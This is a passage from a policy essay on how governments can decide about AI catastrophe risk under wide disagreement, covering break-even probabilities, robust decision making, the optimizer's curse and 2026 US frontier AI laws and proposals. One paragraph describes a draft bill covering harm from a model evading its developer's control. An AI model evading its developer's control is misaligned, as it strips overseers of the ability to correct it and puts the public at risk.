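A more cautious government could act as if the highest plausible probability were correct. In this example, that probability is 20%, so the government would choose strict limits. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate of between 0.001% and 7% for the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They think the 7% is a reason to give the risk more attention, though officials might conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows anything and the risk can be ignored.

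The mathematician Olle Häggström has a similar view of AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h isn't enough if the driver doesn't know where the edge is, so the driver should stop.

Planning for the worst case doesn't always favor stopping AI development, because stopping can have a worst case too. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Cremer and Kemp (2021) also warn in *Democratising Risk* that exceptional actions taken to prevent catastrophe can be dangerous. Suppose strict limits would cut a 20% risk to 10%, but might add as much as 12 percentage points by giving a reckless country the lead. The worst case is 22% with the limits and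 20% without them, so the cautious choice is not to impose them.

Someone also has to decide which probabilities count as plausible. The middle 90% of AI researchers' estimates ranged up to 70%, and a government that planned for 70% would accept far more expensive measures than one that planned for 20%.

### Measures that work across the range

In robust decision making, people look for a policy with acceptable results across the whole range of probabilities, even if it isn't the best at any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

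Such policies have to bring other benefits, which can be subtracted from the cost:

break-even probability = (cost − other benefits)/(loss × share of the risk removed)

If mandatory testing also prevented 0.8 units of harm from ordinary cyberattacks, its break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.2%. If it prevented more than 1 unit, it would be worth having at any probability of catastrophe, and both the sceptics and the concerned group could support it.

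Requiring a measure to be useful even if the risk is zero is too strict as a general rule, though. A sprinkler system can be worth installing in a building that turns out never to catch fire.

The main objection to robust decision making is that the choice depends on what people call acceptable, so two officials could favor opposing policies and both call theirs robust. In the table, if acceptable means never losing more than 1, testing qualifies and strict limits don't. If it means never doing more than 30 worse than the best option, only the limits qualify. At a probability of 0.12%, the limits do 29.4 worse than doing nothing, but at 20%, testing does 51 worse than the limits.

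### Buying information or time

A government could also try to learn more before deciding. Suppose again that the risk is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%. If the government had to choose now, strict limits would have the highest expected value, at 20.3. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would do nothing at 0.12% and impose the limits at 20%, for an expected value of 35. The information would be worth up to the difference, 14.7, or about half the cost of the limits.

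Real studies are imperfect, and one with a 70% chance of pointing to the right figure would be worth only about 2.3. After an alarming result, the government would choose strict limits, as it would have without the study, but after a reassuring one it would switch to testing. If no result would change the decision, the study would be worth nothing.

Karger and colleagues also argue that forecasts of early warning signs help only if the events lead towards a catastrophe and people can do something about them. In the structured debate, even one of the best questions would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about a percentage point, so useful information of this kind may be hard to get.

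Delay can be useful when a decision is hard to reverse. A company that waits three months to release a model can still release it, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

In November, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If that wait continued throughout the period of rapid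 progress, Lifland expects it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

These medians come from a model with wide uncertainty and have the usual weaknesses of long-range forecasts. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, two extra months would help but wouldn't come close to solving the problem.

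The main objection to delay is that it does harm, some of it irreversible. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The extra time also does little good if nobody uses it to make AI safer, or if less careful companies use it to catch up.

### The optimizer's curse

Whatever rule a government uses, the measure it chooses will probably turn out less valuable than it expected. Suppose it compares 30 measures that are each worth 5, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 4. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the typical error in the highest of 30 estimates as about two standard deviations, so the winner will appear to be worth about 13. With only three measures, the typical error is 0.85 standard deviations, and the winner will appear to be worth 8.4.

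Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, because that option is likely to have been overestimated by chance. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, since the best option then usually has the highest estimate.

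The same thing happens in online experiments. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), companies tend to overestimate the effects of the changes they choose to launch after testing. Selection probably also explains part of the analysts' record, because the companies with the highest growth forecasts included many whose forecasts were too high by chance.

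Smith and Winkler's remedy, like that of Mudd and colleagues, is a form of shrinkage. For errors that follow a bell curve, the fraction of the gap between an estimate and the average that you should keep is

variance of true values/(variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose public safety measures are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows the formula's results for an AI measure with a very uncertain estimate and a vaccination programme with a reliable one.

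| Measure | Estimated value | Standard deviation of error | Fraction of gap kept | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety measure | 13 | 8 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| Vaccination programme | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 8.6 |

The correction makes the AI measure look worse than the alternative instead of better. This is a fair reason to be wary of a speculative project that promises more than every well-studied one. But it doesn't show that the AI measure is worthless, since its corrected value is still above average.

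The correction depends on choosing a good average. A government has experience with other safety measures, so it has more evidence for this average than for a base rate of AI catastrophe. That experience might still mislead it if a few measures are worth hundreds of times as much as the rest, because a formula based on a bell curve will then shrink the estimates for the best ones too far.

The curse also applies to doing nothing. A government that rejects a measure because its estimated cost was unusually high has probably overestimated how much it saved.

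### The dispute over costly restrictions

Besides criticizing the quality of the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials have to be able to explain a policy to the people it burdens, especially when it burdens some much more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on openly releasing AI models. Companies and researchers who rely on open models would lose a lot, and the government would have only a speculative number to justify the ban.

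They don't object to companies using such forecasts for private decisions. They also don't object to governments using forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. But they want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make it worse. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

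The reply exposes a real inconsistency. In the break-even formula, saying that a measure is "likely to increase risk" means claiming that the share of the risk it removes is negative, and that claim needs evidence just as much as a claim that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk.

The argument about legitimacy still holds, because it doesn't require the risk to be low. A panel's median estimate of 3% is a poor explanation to give researchers who are forbidden to publish their work. But people who would die in a catastrophe haven't agreed to the risk either, and a government that leaves companies alone is also acting on a belief that reasonable people reject. At most, the argument shows that the greater a policy's burden, and the fewer people who bear it, the better its evidence should be. This counts strongly against strict limits but very little against mandatory testing.

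Narayanan and Kapoor also note that officials interpret probabilities very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a number about a thousand times lower. The break-even calculation helps because it turns a probability into an amount worth paying. At 15%, a measure that would cut a loss of 1,000 by a tenth is worth up to 15, whether or not the person who gave the estimate feels optimistic.

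### What the rules of 2026 depend on

The American states that have passed laws on the most advanced AI have mostly avoided this dispute. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the one in Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
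| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | For developers with over $500 million in annual revenue: publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | For large developers: annual independent audits from 2028 |

These duties depend on a developer's size and on incidents that have already happened. A company has to report an incident whether forecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.12% or 20%. That makes the laws easier to justify to sceptics, and the reports could supply some of the evidence that forecasters lack. But revenue and past incidents may be poor guides to danger, because a small company could build a dangerous system and the first serious incident could be the catastrophe.

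Blocking a model requires some judgment about the future. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model could do at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such dangers to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge. The wording follows California's AI laws.

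Any threshold excludes harms just below it, such as the 49 deaths that TechSpot jokes would apparently be fine. The word "potential" is a bigger problem because it doesn't indicate how likely the harm has to be. A one-in-a-million chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of only $1,000, while a one-in-ten chance is an expected loss of $100 million. Unless the law specifies how likely the harm must be, the judge will have to choose a probability implicitly.

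Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and so rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster".

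This is a good argument for asking how much each measure would reduce the risk, but it doesn't remove the need for a probability. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which is itself a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

Most of the five principles would apply to every new frontier model, however dangerous anyone thinks it is. The exception is a power for the government to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports that power but expects disputed judgment calls, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks. He finds it more promising for the government to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which could avoid some of those judgment calls.

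Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts can judge whether a company took reasonable care after the harm has happened, so they don't need a forecast. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction, so liability works best for smaller disasters. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability isn't enough on its own.

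Amodei's principles are not law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and may pass AI legislation, though the White House may resist.

A law could instead set a numerical limit, for example by banning any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Regulators couldn't enforce this without first deciding whose estimate to use, because the sceptics' and the concerned group's medians differ by a factor of more than 160. A numerical limit makes more sense for something that evaluators can test repeatedly. If a filter blocked all 30,000 varied requests for help with biological weapons in a test, evaluators could be fairly confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar requests.
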